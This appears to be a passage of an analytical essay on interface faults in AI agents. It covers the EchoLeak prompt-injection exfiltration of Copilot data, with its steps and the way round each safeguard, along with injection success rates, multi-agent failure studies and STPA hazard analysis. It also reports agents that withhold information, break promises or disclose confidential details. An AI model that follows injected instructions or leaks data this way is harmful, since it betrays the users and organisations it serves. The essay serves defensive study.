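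Willison (2025), who coined the term "prompt injection", says in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that the name comes from SQL injection. In SQL injection, someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own command separately from the form's contents, so that the database never treats the contents as a command. A language model has no separate input for data. A scaffold can put markers around an email and tell the model not to obey anything between them, but the markers and the warning are also text. Models are useful because they follow instructions in ordinary language, but they cannot reliably tell whose instructions they are reading.

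### How an email could make Copilot leak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using the emails, files and chats that they have permission to see. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found that an outsider could steal this information by sending an employee a single email. They called the flaw EchoLeak, and its official number is CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe an attack that in outline went like this:

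1. The attacker sends an email that looks like normal business but contains instructions.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot's search finds the email, along with internal documents.
3. The model follows the email's instructions and writes confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's browser tries to load the image, and the request carries the details to the attacker.

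The employee did not have to click on anything. Microsoft had tried to block this path in three places, and the researchers got past all three. A classifier looked for injected instructions in incoming text, a filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and the browser could load images only from a list of approved addresses. One approved address belonged to a Microsoft service that would fetch outside content on request, so the browser contacted only Microsoft, and that service passed the data on.

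| Part | What it did | What its designers apparently assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Gave the model the email together with internal files | Text that is relevant to a question is safe to include |
| Model | Acted on instructions in the email | The classifier would catch hostile instructions first |
| Link filter | Let the address through | It recognised every kind of link that mattered |
| Browser | Loaded an image from an approved address | Data sent to an approved address stays with Microsoft |
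| Microsoft service | Fetched content from outside | Nobody would use the request itself to carry secrets |

The classifier and the link filter missed things they were meant to stop, so they arguably failed as components. The search, the browser and the Microsoft service seem to have worked as designed.

Microsoft attempted a fix in April, discovered further problems in May and published its advisory on 11 June 2025, after it had changed the service on its own servers. In *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), Aim Security's co-founder Adir Gruss said that five months was very long for such a repair. One reason for the delay was the time it took to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*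 (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5. EchoLeak was therefore a serious hazard, but as far as anyone knows it never led to a loss.

It is unclear whether customers could have protected themselves, because the researchers who found the vulnerability published two different answers. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, wrote that to the best of their knowledge no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. But Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, a shorter Q&A, blames the default configuration and mentions that organisations can tell Copilot to ignore external emails.

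Similar flaws appeared before and after EchoLeak. In February 2024 a researcher found that an email could make Copilot collect data from an inbox and hide it in a link, which the user then had to click. Microsoft fixed this in July 2024, according to *Trust No AI* (2024). An attack called ShadowLeak used an email against ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. The request that sent the data out came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers might not have detected it. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) describes SearchLeak, another Copilot flaw, which researchers disclosed in June 2026. It combined prompt injection with other weaknesses and needed a click.

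### Three capabilities that are dangerous together

Willison argues that this kind of data theft requires a system with three capabilities, which he calls the "lethal trifecta": it can read private data, take in text that an attacker could have written, and send information outside. If an assistant reads private files and strangers' emails but cannot send anything out, an attacker may trick it into writing a bad summary but cannot use it to steal the files.

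The combination can arise without anyone designing it. Suppose one company makes a tool that reads a mailbox but cannot send email. It gives a model private data and text written by strangers, but no way to send data out. Another company makes a tool that fetches web pages. This tool has no access to private data, but it exposes the model to strangers' text and lets it send data out, because the address of a requested page can contain data. Each company could test its own tool and truthfully report that the tool cannot leak a user's emails, but a user who installs both gives the model all three capabilities. Willison is particularly worried about the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, because it encourages people to mix tools from different sources.

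A fault tree would join these three conditions at an AND gate with a fourth, that the model follows the attacker's instructions. An AND gate is reassuring when the faults beneath it are rare and random, as the Minuteman analysts assumed. Here two of the conditions are permanent features of the product and the attacker supplies the hostile text on purpose, so the only uncertainty left is whether the model follows the instructions.

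The rule covers theft but not sabotage. An agent that reads public bug reports and can delete files can do damage without private data or an outside channel. The outside channel can also be hard to recognise, so someone who checks a system against Willison's list may wrongly conclude that it has none. Copilot could not send emails by itself, and a designer could easily have thought that this ruled out an outside channel. Microsoft (2025) points out that even the fact that an agent has called a tool can leak one bit of information if an attacker can observe the call.

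### The confused deputy

Programs misused other people's authority long before language models existed. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from around 1977 about a compiler on a computer that many customers shared. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a system directory, so engineers gave it permission to write to files there, and the same directory held the company's billing records. A customer named the billing file as the one to receive debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

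The compiler had permission to change that file, but the customer did not. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it acted for both the customer and the system's operators and had no way to specify whose authority it was using for a particular file. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until engineers added the permission. Similarly, the tail plug on Mercury-Redstone 1 became dangerous when the rocket above it got heavier.

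Hardy's remedy was a "capability", a reference that identifies a file and carries the right to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A customer with no right to use the billing file would have no capability for that file to give the compiler.

Ravia makes essentially this comparison for EchoLeak, likening the email to a program with few privileges that uses a more privileged one to reach protected data. The comparison is good, but the model's problem is worse. Hardy's compiler could identify which file name came from the customer, and lacked only a way to act on that information. A model may not be able to identify which sentences in its input came from the user. If it holds a capability for the user's files and another for sending messages, an injected instruction can still make it use both. Capabilities help mainly by limiting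 what an AI agent can do during one task, so that an agent summarising a stranger's email cannot also open the contracts.

### How often injections succeed

The most detailed figures from 2026 are in the system cards that Anthropic publishes with its models. In the September card for Claude Fable 5.1, attackers' overall success rates against the model range from 0.1 percent to more than 50 percent, depending on the test and the number of tries.

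The lowest figure comes from a fixed set of 1,804 attacks, which the security company Gray Swan selected from public competitions in which people tried to hijack AI agents. The selected attacks had worked across several models. They cover 37 scenarios in coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen, and they aim at serious harm such as stealing data or spending money. Against Fable 5.1, an attacker succeeded 0.1 percent of the time with one try and 1.0 percent with 15 tries. Most successes came when the model was operating a computer. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2 percent within 15 tries, and most others were between 24 and 53 percent.

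A fixed set of attacks cannot adjust to a new defence, so Gray Swan also built Shade, an attacking program that learns. It trained Shade against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each of those scenarios against the new model. A newer version trained for longer and on more varied attacks.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Without injection probes | With injection probes |
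|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks, 15 tries | 1.0% | Not reported |
| Older Shade, share of attempts | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Older Shade, scenarios broken at least once | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Newer Shade, share of attempts | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Newer Shade, scenarios broken at least once | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |

(Probes are an extra safeguard that inspects what a tool returns before the model acts on it.)

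Anthropic calls the Shade tests deliberately permissive, because a real attacker does not know the target system and risks detection with every attempt. This is a fair point about a company's private agent, but it is weaker for a product that thousands of companies use in much the same form, since an attacker can rehearse on a copy. Aim's researchers spent about three months studying Copilot before they sent anything to Microsoft.

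Every successful attack behind the 57 percent came through an older model, Opus 4.8, which answers in place of Fable 5.1 when Anthropic's classifier flags a request as dangerous hacking. The classifier sent about 64 percent of the requests in the newer Shade test to Opus 4.8, so Shade must have succeeded on roughly 0.57/0.64, or 89 percent, of the requests that Opus 4.8 answered. The safeguard against hacking requests therefore made these attacks more likely to succeed, because it passed requests to a more vulnerable model. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

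Fable 5.1 itself may still be vulnerable, because the classifier did not choose requests at random and may have diverted the attacks most likely to work. In its July card, Anthropic tested Opus 5 without the extra safeguards, and 0.56 percent of the older Shade's attempts succeeded. The September card gives a rate of 2.68 percent, with Opus 4.8 answering 57 percent of the requests. The fallback to Opus 4.8 is probably the main reason for the increase.

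Anthropic's test of Opus 5 as a browser agent also received wide publicity in July. The test covered 129 environments, with ten attempts in each. Without safeguards, 3.7 percent of the attempts succeeded, and none did when Anthropic switched on its probes and a second classifier that blocks dangerous actions. The Decoder reported the result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. No successes in 1,290 attempts is a very good result, but it is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.2 percent, even if we treat the attempts as independent. In September Anthropic said its browser attacks were first developed against an older model, so they may understate what an attacker could do after studying the new one.

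Academic results are less encouraging. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October with 40 tasks, found that attacks compromised an average of 19.6 percent of runs as judged by a language model, or 15.4 percent by a simpler automatic check. Newer models were not always safer, and attacks succeeded in 26.3 percent of runs with GPT-5 but 8.4 percent with the smaller GPT-5-Nano. Many of the models in the benchmark are older than those in Anthropic's cards, so the average is weak evidence about the best current systems.

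Comparisons between companies are also difficult to interpret. Anthropic tested its own models with known settings but reached its rivals' models through their public services, which may have had further safeguards. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a Shade test on 85 recorded agent tasks, warns that the attacker was trained against Claude models. Another company's model might look safer only because Shade was trained less against it.

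### Training the model or restricting the system

One response is to train models to ignore instructions in fetched text, and to add classifiers that catch attacks that the training misses. This has made a large difference. In the fixed-attack test, the attack success rate within 15 tries was 6.5 percent for Fable 5 and 1.0 percent for Fable 5.1. Developers also like this approach because it lets the product keep all its functions.

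But even a small success rate can be too high, because an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of working, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Willison similarly argues that stopping 95 percent of attacks, as some products claim to do, is a failing grade in web security.

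Resisting instructions in outside text also makes a model less useful. A programmer may well want an agent to follow the installation instructions on a web page, which a model that ignores every instruction there cannot do. Microsoft's Spotlighting technique marks or encodes outside text so that the model can recognise it, but Microsoft acknowledges that its variants differ in how much they affect the model's work. Probes add computation and can block harmless text by mistake.

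The other response is to assume that some injections will succeed and to design the system to limit the harm they can do. Microsoft recommends this assumption in its guidance to developers. The system can refuse to load external images, give the agent access to fewer files, or require a person to approve an action. In Outlook, for example, Copilot can draft an email, but the user has to send it. Microsoft's researchers have also developed FIDES, which applies information-flow control, a method of tracking where data came from and restricting what it may influence. Such a system can block a payment because a stranger's text affected the request, without judging whether the text was hostile.

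Microsoft calls protections of this kind deterministic because they can guarantee that a particular attack will fail, but the guarantee covers only the paths the designers thought of. The link filter and list of approved addresses were fixed rules, and EchoLeak got data out through gaps in them. Willison observes that companies usually respond to a new attack by blocking the path it used to get data out, and the series of Copilot flaws from 2024 to 2026 suggests that there are many such paths. A stronger design would keep private data away from any session that has read a stranger's text.

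That design also makes the system less useful than the alternative. Reddy and Gujral accept that separating external emails from internal documents would make Copilot ignore some relevant information. An employee who asks whether a contract allows what a customer wants needs Copilot to read both the customer's email and the contract. An agent that pays invoices has to let outside text influence a payment, since the amount is in the invoice. Requiring approval solves this only if people read what they approve, and someone who sees fifty requests a day may stop reading them. Microsoft describes these trade-offs without measuring them, so it is hard to say how much usefulness a company loses.

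The choice should depend on what an attacker could achieve. For an agent that summarises public web pages, a well-trained model is probably enough. If the agent can reach payroll records or move money, a 1 percent failure rate is unacceptable and restrictions are worth the loss of convenience. Designers should use a hazard analysis to decide where to put them.

### Model weakness or interface fault

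The official record treats EchoLeak as something close to an interface fault. Microsoft's entry in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* puts it in a class of weakness where one component passes on text without neutralising the parts that a "downstream component" could misread. The general definition of this class, reproduced in stack.watch's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), refers to unverified assumptions about what is data and what is control. In EchoLeak, the search delivered text that anyone could have written, and the rest of the system treated it as no less trustworthy than the company's own files.

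The case for calling EchoLeak a model weakness is that a better model would have ignored the instructions in the email. A person who reads a stranger's letter aloud to an employer does not usually carry out the orders in it. Models differ widely in how well they resist the same attacks, which shows that training can improve this ability. A laboratory can also find the weakness by testing a model with simulated tools, without the rest of the product.

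EchoLeak is better described as an interface fault, although it depended on a weakness in the model. The model can follow instructions hidden in the data it reads, and that weakness exists wherever the model runs. The leak also needed other parts of the system, including a search that mixed external and internal text, a browser that loaded images automatically and a trusted service that forwarded requests. Fixing any one of these would have stopped that version of the attack, and Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers without waiting for a model that could not be fooled.

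Prompt injection is harder to repair than the older interface faults it resembles. Engineers could fit a longer ground cable to the Redstone, and programmers can send a database its commands and data separately. Nobody has yet built an equally dependable separation into a language model. Gruss thinks the lasting remedy will be either a model that distinguishes instructions from data much better or compulsory controls in the software around it. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

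## How many failures in teams of AI agents come from the links between them

EchoLeak was an interface fault in a widely used AI product, but one case can't show how common such faults are. The closest AI counterpart to a count of missile interface failures covers teams of agents, which divide a job and message each other. The agents often run the same model with different instructions, such as to act as a "programmer" or a "tester". Every message crosses an interface, because the sender has to guess what the receiver needs.

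Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 traces from seven open-source systems for *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* A trace is the complete log of one team's attempt at one task, such as writing a chess program or solving a maths problem. The teams failed at 41 to 87 percent of their tasks, depending on the system.

### Fourteen types of failure

Six experts read 150 of the traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines, and noted what went wrong without a list prepared in advance. Three annotators then labelled 15 traces independently, in rounds of five, and revised the definitions after each round. Their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

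OpenAI's o1 model labelled the full set. It matched the human labels 94 percent of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.77. Kappa is κ = (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the actual agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, so c must have been about 0.74. Chance agreement is this high because most types of failure are absent from most traces. The model missed 23 percent of the labels that people had assigned, and about 17 percent of the labels it assigned were wrong.

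| Group | Type of failure | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeating finished steps | 15.7% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeying the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Disobeying an assigned role | 1.5% |
| Inter-agent misalignment (32.35%) | Acting differently from one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
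| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| Verification (23.5%) | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |
| | Checking partly or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Stopping too early | 6.2% |

A single trace can have several labels, but the shares add up to 100 percent, so they are shares of all the labels. The group totals also depend on the sample. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives 36.94 percent for the inter-agent group, apparently from an earlier version of the study with just over 200 traces.

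### A repair that never reached the Planner

In HyperAgent, one of the seven systems, a Planner directs a Navigator that searches the code, an Editor that changes it and an Executor that runs it. In one trace, these agents had to fix a bug in pylint, a program that checks Python code. Pylint printed a long technical error report instead of a short message when a user typed an option it did not recognise.

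1. The Navigator found the function that produced the error.
2. Its "final answer" gave the cause and included code for a repair.
3. The message that reached the Planner named the file and the function and quoted some code, but it left out the cause and the repair.
4. The Planner thanked the Navigator and proposed to investigate how to change the error handling, which the Navigator had already worked out.

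The interface fault lies between steps 2 and 3. The Navigator had searched well, and the Planner responded sensibly to the message it got. The Navigator's final answer included the repair, so the scaffold may have dropped it while turning that answer into a message. If so, a better model would not have helped.

Cemri and colleagues labelled this trace as a mismatch between reasoning and action. In another HyperAgent trace, about a plotting library, the Navigator also worked out a possible repair and did not pass it on, but they labelled that one "withholding information". The two cases are very similar, so the 0.85 percent figure for withholding is probably too low.

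A trace about painting rooms illustrates ignored input. A painter has to paint 12 rooms at seven hours each and has finished five. One agent answered that 14 hours of work remained. It then received another agent's correct answer of 49 and accepted most of the reasoning, but objected that the calculation should be 84 − 35 = 49 instead of 84 − (7 × 5) = 49, which is the same calculation, and kept its answer of 14. The correct information had crossed the interface intact, and anyone could reproduce the mistake by giving the same text to a single model, so this is closer to a component failure than an interface failure.

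### How many of the labels are interface faults

There is good reason to doubt that all the failures grouped as "inter-agent misalignment", about a third of the total, came from the links between agents. In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) applied the same 14 types to 310 traces of an agent that investigates faults in computer systems. This agent worked alone with its tools. The largest type in the inter-agent group, a mismatch between reasoning and action, still appeared in 92 percent of the failed runs with the model Kimi-K2, so it evidently doesn't require a second agent.

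Withholding information and ignoring another agent's input are the only types of failure that clearly come from the links between agents, and together they make up 2.75 percent of the labels. The total rises to about 9.6 percent if we include failures to ask for clarification, which often concern another agent.

But some interface faults are in the other groups. In one trace, an assistant correctly reported that a problem about ribbon was unsolvable because it gave no measurements. Its partner, apparently set up to accept only a boxed answer, kept telling it to continue and to put the answer in a box. Cemri and colleagues classified this as a failure to recognise when to stop, which they list under system design. If every failure with that label and every failure in the inter-agent group were an interface fault, interface faults would make up about 45 percent of failures.

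The published labels are therefore compatible with a share anywhere from about 3 to 45 percent. That range is too wide to read much into its middle being not far from the share of interface problems in the Air Force's 1963 design briefs, which was just under a third.

### Changing the organisation and keeping the model

Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair two of the systems without changing the model. One was ChatDev, which imitates a software company, with agents for roles such as chief executive, programmer and tester. The first change, to its instructions, allowed only a superior to end a conversation and required the tester to look for unusual cases. The second, to its organisation, replaced a single pass through the company with a loop that ran until the chief technology officer agreed that the team had dealt with every review, or until it reached a maximum number of rounds.

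In AG2, a student agent and an assistant solved maths problems together. The new instructions added a section on checking the answer. The new organisation had three agents (a problem solver, a coder and a verifier), and only the verifier could end the discussion.

| Test | Original | New instructions | New organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, 32 programming tasks | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatDev, HumanEval (short programming problems) | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |
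| AG2 with GPT-4, 200 maths problems | 84.75% | 89.75% | 85.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, 200 maths problems | 84.25% | 89.0% | 88.8% |

The largest improvement was from eight tasks to 13 (25.0 to 40.6 percent). If we treat the two sets of runs as independent, this increase is about 1.35 times its standard error, so it could well be luck. The AG2 results are more reliable because the researchers repeated those experiments six times. The new organisation improved AG2's results with GPT-4o but made no clear difference with GPT-4.

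These experiments show that the model was not the only limit on what the teams could do, but not that bad links caused the original failures. A verifier can raise the score by catching a model's arithmetic mistake, even if every message was perfect. ChatDev's loop also gave the team more attempts at each task. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have had to give the old organisation the same number of attempts.

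The counts for two openly published models are more informative about cause. Each number below is how many of 100 traces were labelled "not recognising when to stop".

| Model | ChatDev | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 94 | 3 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 97 | 76 |

MetaGPT also imitates a software company, but its agents work more like an assembly line. With Qwen, changing the organisation almost eliminated the problem, but the same change helped much less with CodeLlama, a smaller and weaker model. This failure therefore depends on the combination of model and organisation.

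*When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026) found a similar benefit from dividing coding work differently. Agents working in parallel on separate files produced conflicting interfaces, and their code passed 57.7 percent of tests, barely more than the 56.8 percent for working through the files in sequence. Keeping closely related files together raised the pass rate to 68.1 percent.

### Problems with the count

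Cemri and colleagues picked their first five systems to cover different designs, so the seven are not a random sample of AI products. Three of them, AG2, MetaGPT and ChatDev, supplied 83 percent of the traces. Commercial systems such as Manus are missing because their makers do not release full traces. The choice of sample can change the share of interface faults, as with Lutz's study of spacecraft software.

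The models are also old. Most traces used GPT-4o or its contemporaries, and 200 used CodeLlama-7b, which averaged 6.9 labels per trace compared with 2.5 for Qwen. Any percentage calculated from the pooled labels is therefore heavily influenced by a weak model.

Even a correct label may not explain a failure. Cemri and colleagues say that an agent may disobey a requirement because of a badly designed team, a vague request or a limitation of the model, and all three cases get the same label. Some labels are also common in successful runs. MetaGPT disobeyed the task's requirements in 33 percent of its successful runs and 17 percent of its failed ones. The researchers call withholding information one of the "fatal" types of failure because it appeared only in failed runs, but the percentages suggest that it appeared in just one run in each of two systems.

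Other researchers have found such labelling difficult. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators each named the exact types of failure and where the failure occurred, and a fourth made the final decision. All three had fully supported that decision in 35 percent of cases, and none had in 19 percent. *MASIF* (2026) re-examined 1,048 of the Cemri traces and some others, looking for errors that do not stop a run. When people checked 45 traces, they found 21 errors that the study's AI judge had missed.

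Finally, the count does not measure harm. Repeating a step wastes a little money, but revealing a secret may do serious damage even when the team finishes its task. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that represented a supplier and its customer in a dispute. They agreed on a payment of $24,000 and passed all ten checks of the result. But the supplier's agent had disclosed confidential information about the cause of the incident, and it scored four out of ten for its conduct. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) reports that teams may do a job better than single agents while behaving worse.

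### One agent or two

A better way to measure how much links reduce success is to give the same job to one agent and then to two. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 652 programming tasks, each requiring two new features in the same software. The features were compatible, but the code for them usually overlapped. Each agent in a pair wrote one feature in its own copy of the software and could send messages to the other. Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25 percent of the time, about half as often as one agent that wrote both features.

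Messages between agents reduced conflicting edits but did not significantly raise the success rate. In one case the agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed the values their code should use. The researchers read 50 failed traces and attributed 42 percent of the failures to an agent that had been told its partner's plan but acted as if that work would not exist, 32 percent to an agent breaking a promise, and 26 percent to a breakdown in communication itself.

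In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four. If each agent independently did its own part correctly with probability √0.686 ≈ 0.83, three agents would succeed 57 percent of the time and four 47 percent. The actual decline was steeper. If instead every pair of agents had to fit together, each with probability 0.686, three agents would have three pairs and succeed 32 percent of the time, while four would have six pairs and succeed 10 percent of the time. The results fall between the two calculations, which suggests that the links added failures of their own, although their effect grew more slowly than the number of pairs.

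### Whether newer models coordinate better

In May 2026, CooperBench (2026) published runs with the newer GPT-5.5, with the agents organised in several ways. When one agent led the team and combined the work, it resolved most of the conflicts, and most of the remaining failures came from the leader combining the work badly. In another arrangement, the agents could fetch each other's code, and in 32 percent of cases both submitted the same solution, so one feature was lost. CooperBench concluded that the difficulty was in combining the code rather than writing it.

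Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, tested 11 models on puzzles that one agent could usually solve with all the information, then split the information between two copies of the same model. The weakest models lost roughly half of their success. Stronger models lost steadily less, but even the best lost some. The agents recovered about 38 percent of the loss when instructed to state only known facts, ask for missing ones, combine both halves and recalculate the answer. The most capable models tested, such as GPT-5, are no longer the best available, so today's leading models may lose less.

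Other tests do not show steady improvement. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) told agents to maximise the group's revenue in a task where helping others had no downside. OpenAI's o3 reached 17 percent of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 percent. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by doing so. The researchers had automated one side of the communication to separate poor cooperation from poor ability, so this is a weakness of the models more than an interface fault.

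*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) tested whether agents would use a shared store of information to coordinate without being asked. GPT-6 Astra did so in 50 of 50 trials, Claude Sonnet 5 in two of 50, and the smaller, older Claude Haiku 4.5 in 40 of 40. A model's maker and training seem to matter here as much as its general ability.

On balance, stronger models probably lose less from working together when their instructions tell them to share what they know, but the failures have not disappeared. None of these studies repeats the Cemri count on the same systems with current models, so there is no direct comparison over time. The share of failures due to links could even rise while their number falls. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, a team fails 30 because of one agent's mistake and ten because of a bad link. If a better model reduces these to five and five,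 link failures have halved, but their share has doubled from 25 to 50 percent. (These numbers are invented.)

Shekkizhar and colleagues studied agents working for different people or organisations in more than 2,500 runs, using some of the newest models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. They do not claim to measure how often each failure happens, but no agent in any run went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Agents with a directory of colleagues often contacted nobody unless the task said who had the missing documents. One agent said an expert's report was "not provided" when another agent had it and the first needed to ask for it.

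## Hazard analysis of an AI agent and its tools

Hazard analysis is used to find possible failures before they happen, whereas the studies of agent teams counted failures afterwards. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a natural choice for AI agents because it can find dangers that arise even when every part is working. Leveson and John Thomas set out the method in their *STPA Handbook* (2018). They treat a system as a chain of controllers, each giving commands to something below it and getting information back. A controller can be a person, a program or a company.

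The analysis has four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which means working out who commands what and what information comes back.
3. Go through each command and ask when it would be unsafe.
4. Trace the scenarios that could produce an unsafe command, or that could turn a safe command into a dangerous action.

### A worked example

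Suppose an office worker called Maria has an agent that reads her email and updates her calendar. The scaffold gives the model one tool to read mail, one to list calendar events, and one to create or change an event. No tool sends email, so a designer might conclude that the agent cannot reveal anything to outsiders.

The analyst starts with two losses: private information reaches the wrong person, and somebody misses an important appointment. Two hazards could lead to them.

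- H1: someone can see calendar text that Maria has not agreed to show them.
- H2: the calendar gives a time that the participants have not agreed on.

The second step gives a control structure with four controllers.

| Controller | Commands it gives | Information it gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Maria | Tells the agent what to do and approves changes | The agent's summaries and her own calendar |
| Model | Requests a tool call | Emails, events and replies, in the form the scaffold presents them |
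| Scaffold | Passes the call to the calendar service or refuses it | The service's reply |
| Calendar service | Stores the event and sends invitations | Guests' acceptances and refusals |

The last row shows that the designer was wrong. Calendar services commonly email an invitation, including the event's description, to anyone added to the guest list, so the agent can send text outside the company with the tool for changing events.

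In the third step, the analyst checks each command against four types of unsafe control action. For the command "change an event", the result might look like this:

| Type | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The command is missing when the system needs it | Both sides agree by email to move a meeting, but the agent leaves it where it was | H2 |
| Giving the command is unsafe | The agent invites a client to an event whose description contains Maria's private notes about that client | H1 |
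| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent moves a meeting before the other side has accepted the new time | H2 |
| The command stops too soon or goes on too long | Maria asks the agent to move ten weekly meetings, and it moves six | H2 |

The model can call three tools, so there are 12 boxes for the model alone, some of which will be empty. Adding another tool with one command adds four boxes, however many tools there are already, so the list stays manageable. The fourth step, which is harder, covers the interactions between tools.

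Take the client who receives Maria's private notes. At least four scenarios could lead to this:

- An email from the client asks for the invitation, and the model treats it as an instruction from Maria. This is prompt injection.
- The scaffold shortens long descriptions before it shows them to the model, so the model never sees the notes.
- The client has the same name as one of Maria's colleagues, and the model picks the wrong address.
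- The notes used to be hidden from guests, but the calendar service has changed a default setting and now includes them.

The shortened description and the changed default are interface faults. Picking the wrong address is closer to a component failure in the model.

The analyst then writes a constraint that would prevent the unsafe command. A first attempt might be:

*The scaffold must refuse any call that adds a guest from outside the company, unless Maria has approved it.*

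The scaffold can check this from the address, whatever the model has concluded about the guest. But suppose the client is already on the guest list and the model copies a private note into the description. The call adds nobody, so the scaffold allows it, and the client gets the note anyway. It is better to write the constraint about the result of the call:

*Before an event call runs, the scaffold must work out what text each person outside the company would be able to see afterwards. If anyone would see text that they could not see before, the scaffold must refuse the call unless Maria has approved that text for that address.*

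This covers both calls but not the changed default, because the scaffold would still be using the old rules about what guests can see. The calendar's supplier would have to announce the change, or somebody would have to test for it, perhaps by inviting a dummy guest every night and reading what arrives. The constraint also does not prevent missed appointments. And Maria will have to approve something whenever she arranges a meeting with a client, which brings back the problem of approvals that nobody reads.

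### Rules on data and on the order of tool calls

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, apply STPA to a similar agent and try to turn the results into rules that software can enforce. Their agent resolves calendar clashes and can list events, change an event and send email. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at noon, when they already have a meeting with a colleague, Bob. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the medical appointment in its email to colleagues. There is no attacker, and the calendar and email tools work correctly.

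Doshi and colleagues begin with the people the agent affects, listing what each person values and defining a corresponding loss for each value. The user values privacy, so one requirement is that notification emails contain only essential details. The other people at a meeting value prompt news of changes, so a second requirement is that everyone attending hears about a change promptly.

A model might not follow requirements written in ordinary language, so the next step is to restate each requirement as a rule about tool calls.

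- Data flow: the details of an event are private to the people attending it, and so is anything derived from them. An email must not contain anything that is private from its recipient.
- Sequence: after each change to an event, the agent must immediately send one email to every person attending.

Bob is attending the work meeting but not the medical appointment. The agent can therefore tell him the title of the meeting but not the title of the appointment.

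Software outside the agent would intercept each tool call and apply the rules. It would block some flows of data, require certain calls, let safe calls through, and ask the user about the rest. To do this, it needs information about which data is private. The Model Context Protocol, the common standard for connecting tools, provides only optional hints about this. Doshi and colleagues want every tool to carry labels for what it can do, how confidential its data is, and how trustworthy its output is. A label could also be "unsure", in which case the software would ask the user.

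So far they have tested the idea only in a formal model. They described the agent, tools and rules in Alloy, a language based on logic, and a program then searched every sequence of steps up to a fixed length for a violation. Without the rules, it quickly found a sequence that put private data in an outgoing email. With the rules, it found no violations, and the agent could still create an event, move it and notify people. That the agent could still do these tasks matters because rules that blocked every action would also prevent violations. The test did not include a real language model, mailbox or calendar. They still plan to build the software that intercepts calls and to study how often it would interrupt users.

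The proof also covers only the connections in the formal model. If the calendar service sends its own invitations, as Maria's does, private text can leave through the call that changes an event, and a rule about the email tool will not stop it. Minuteman's fault trees were limited in the same way, because they covered only the causes that someone had drawn.

Two sensible rules can also conflict. Doshi and colleagues suggest, as one option among several, a cautious policy that would stop the agent from sending email once it has listed the user's events. But the agent will normally have to list events to find a clash, and the sequence rule requires it to send an email after it moves a meeting. An agent bound by both rules could not resolve a clash without breaking one of them. A search in Alloy should reveal such a conflict, which is a good reason to check all the rules together.

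The labels are harder to check. A label is a promise from the tool's maker, so a wrong label is an interface fault. Doshi and colleagues would generally trust a company's own tools, and for others they suggest using only trusted suppliers or certifying the labels. They also limit the method to agents with a narrow task, because precise safety requirements are difficult to write for an agent that can do almost anything. This is a serious restriction, since many people want agents for their flexibility.

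### Using a language model to do the analysis

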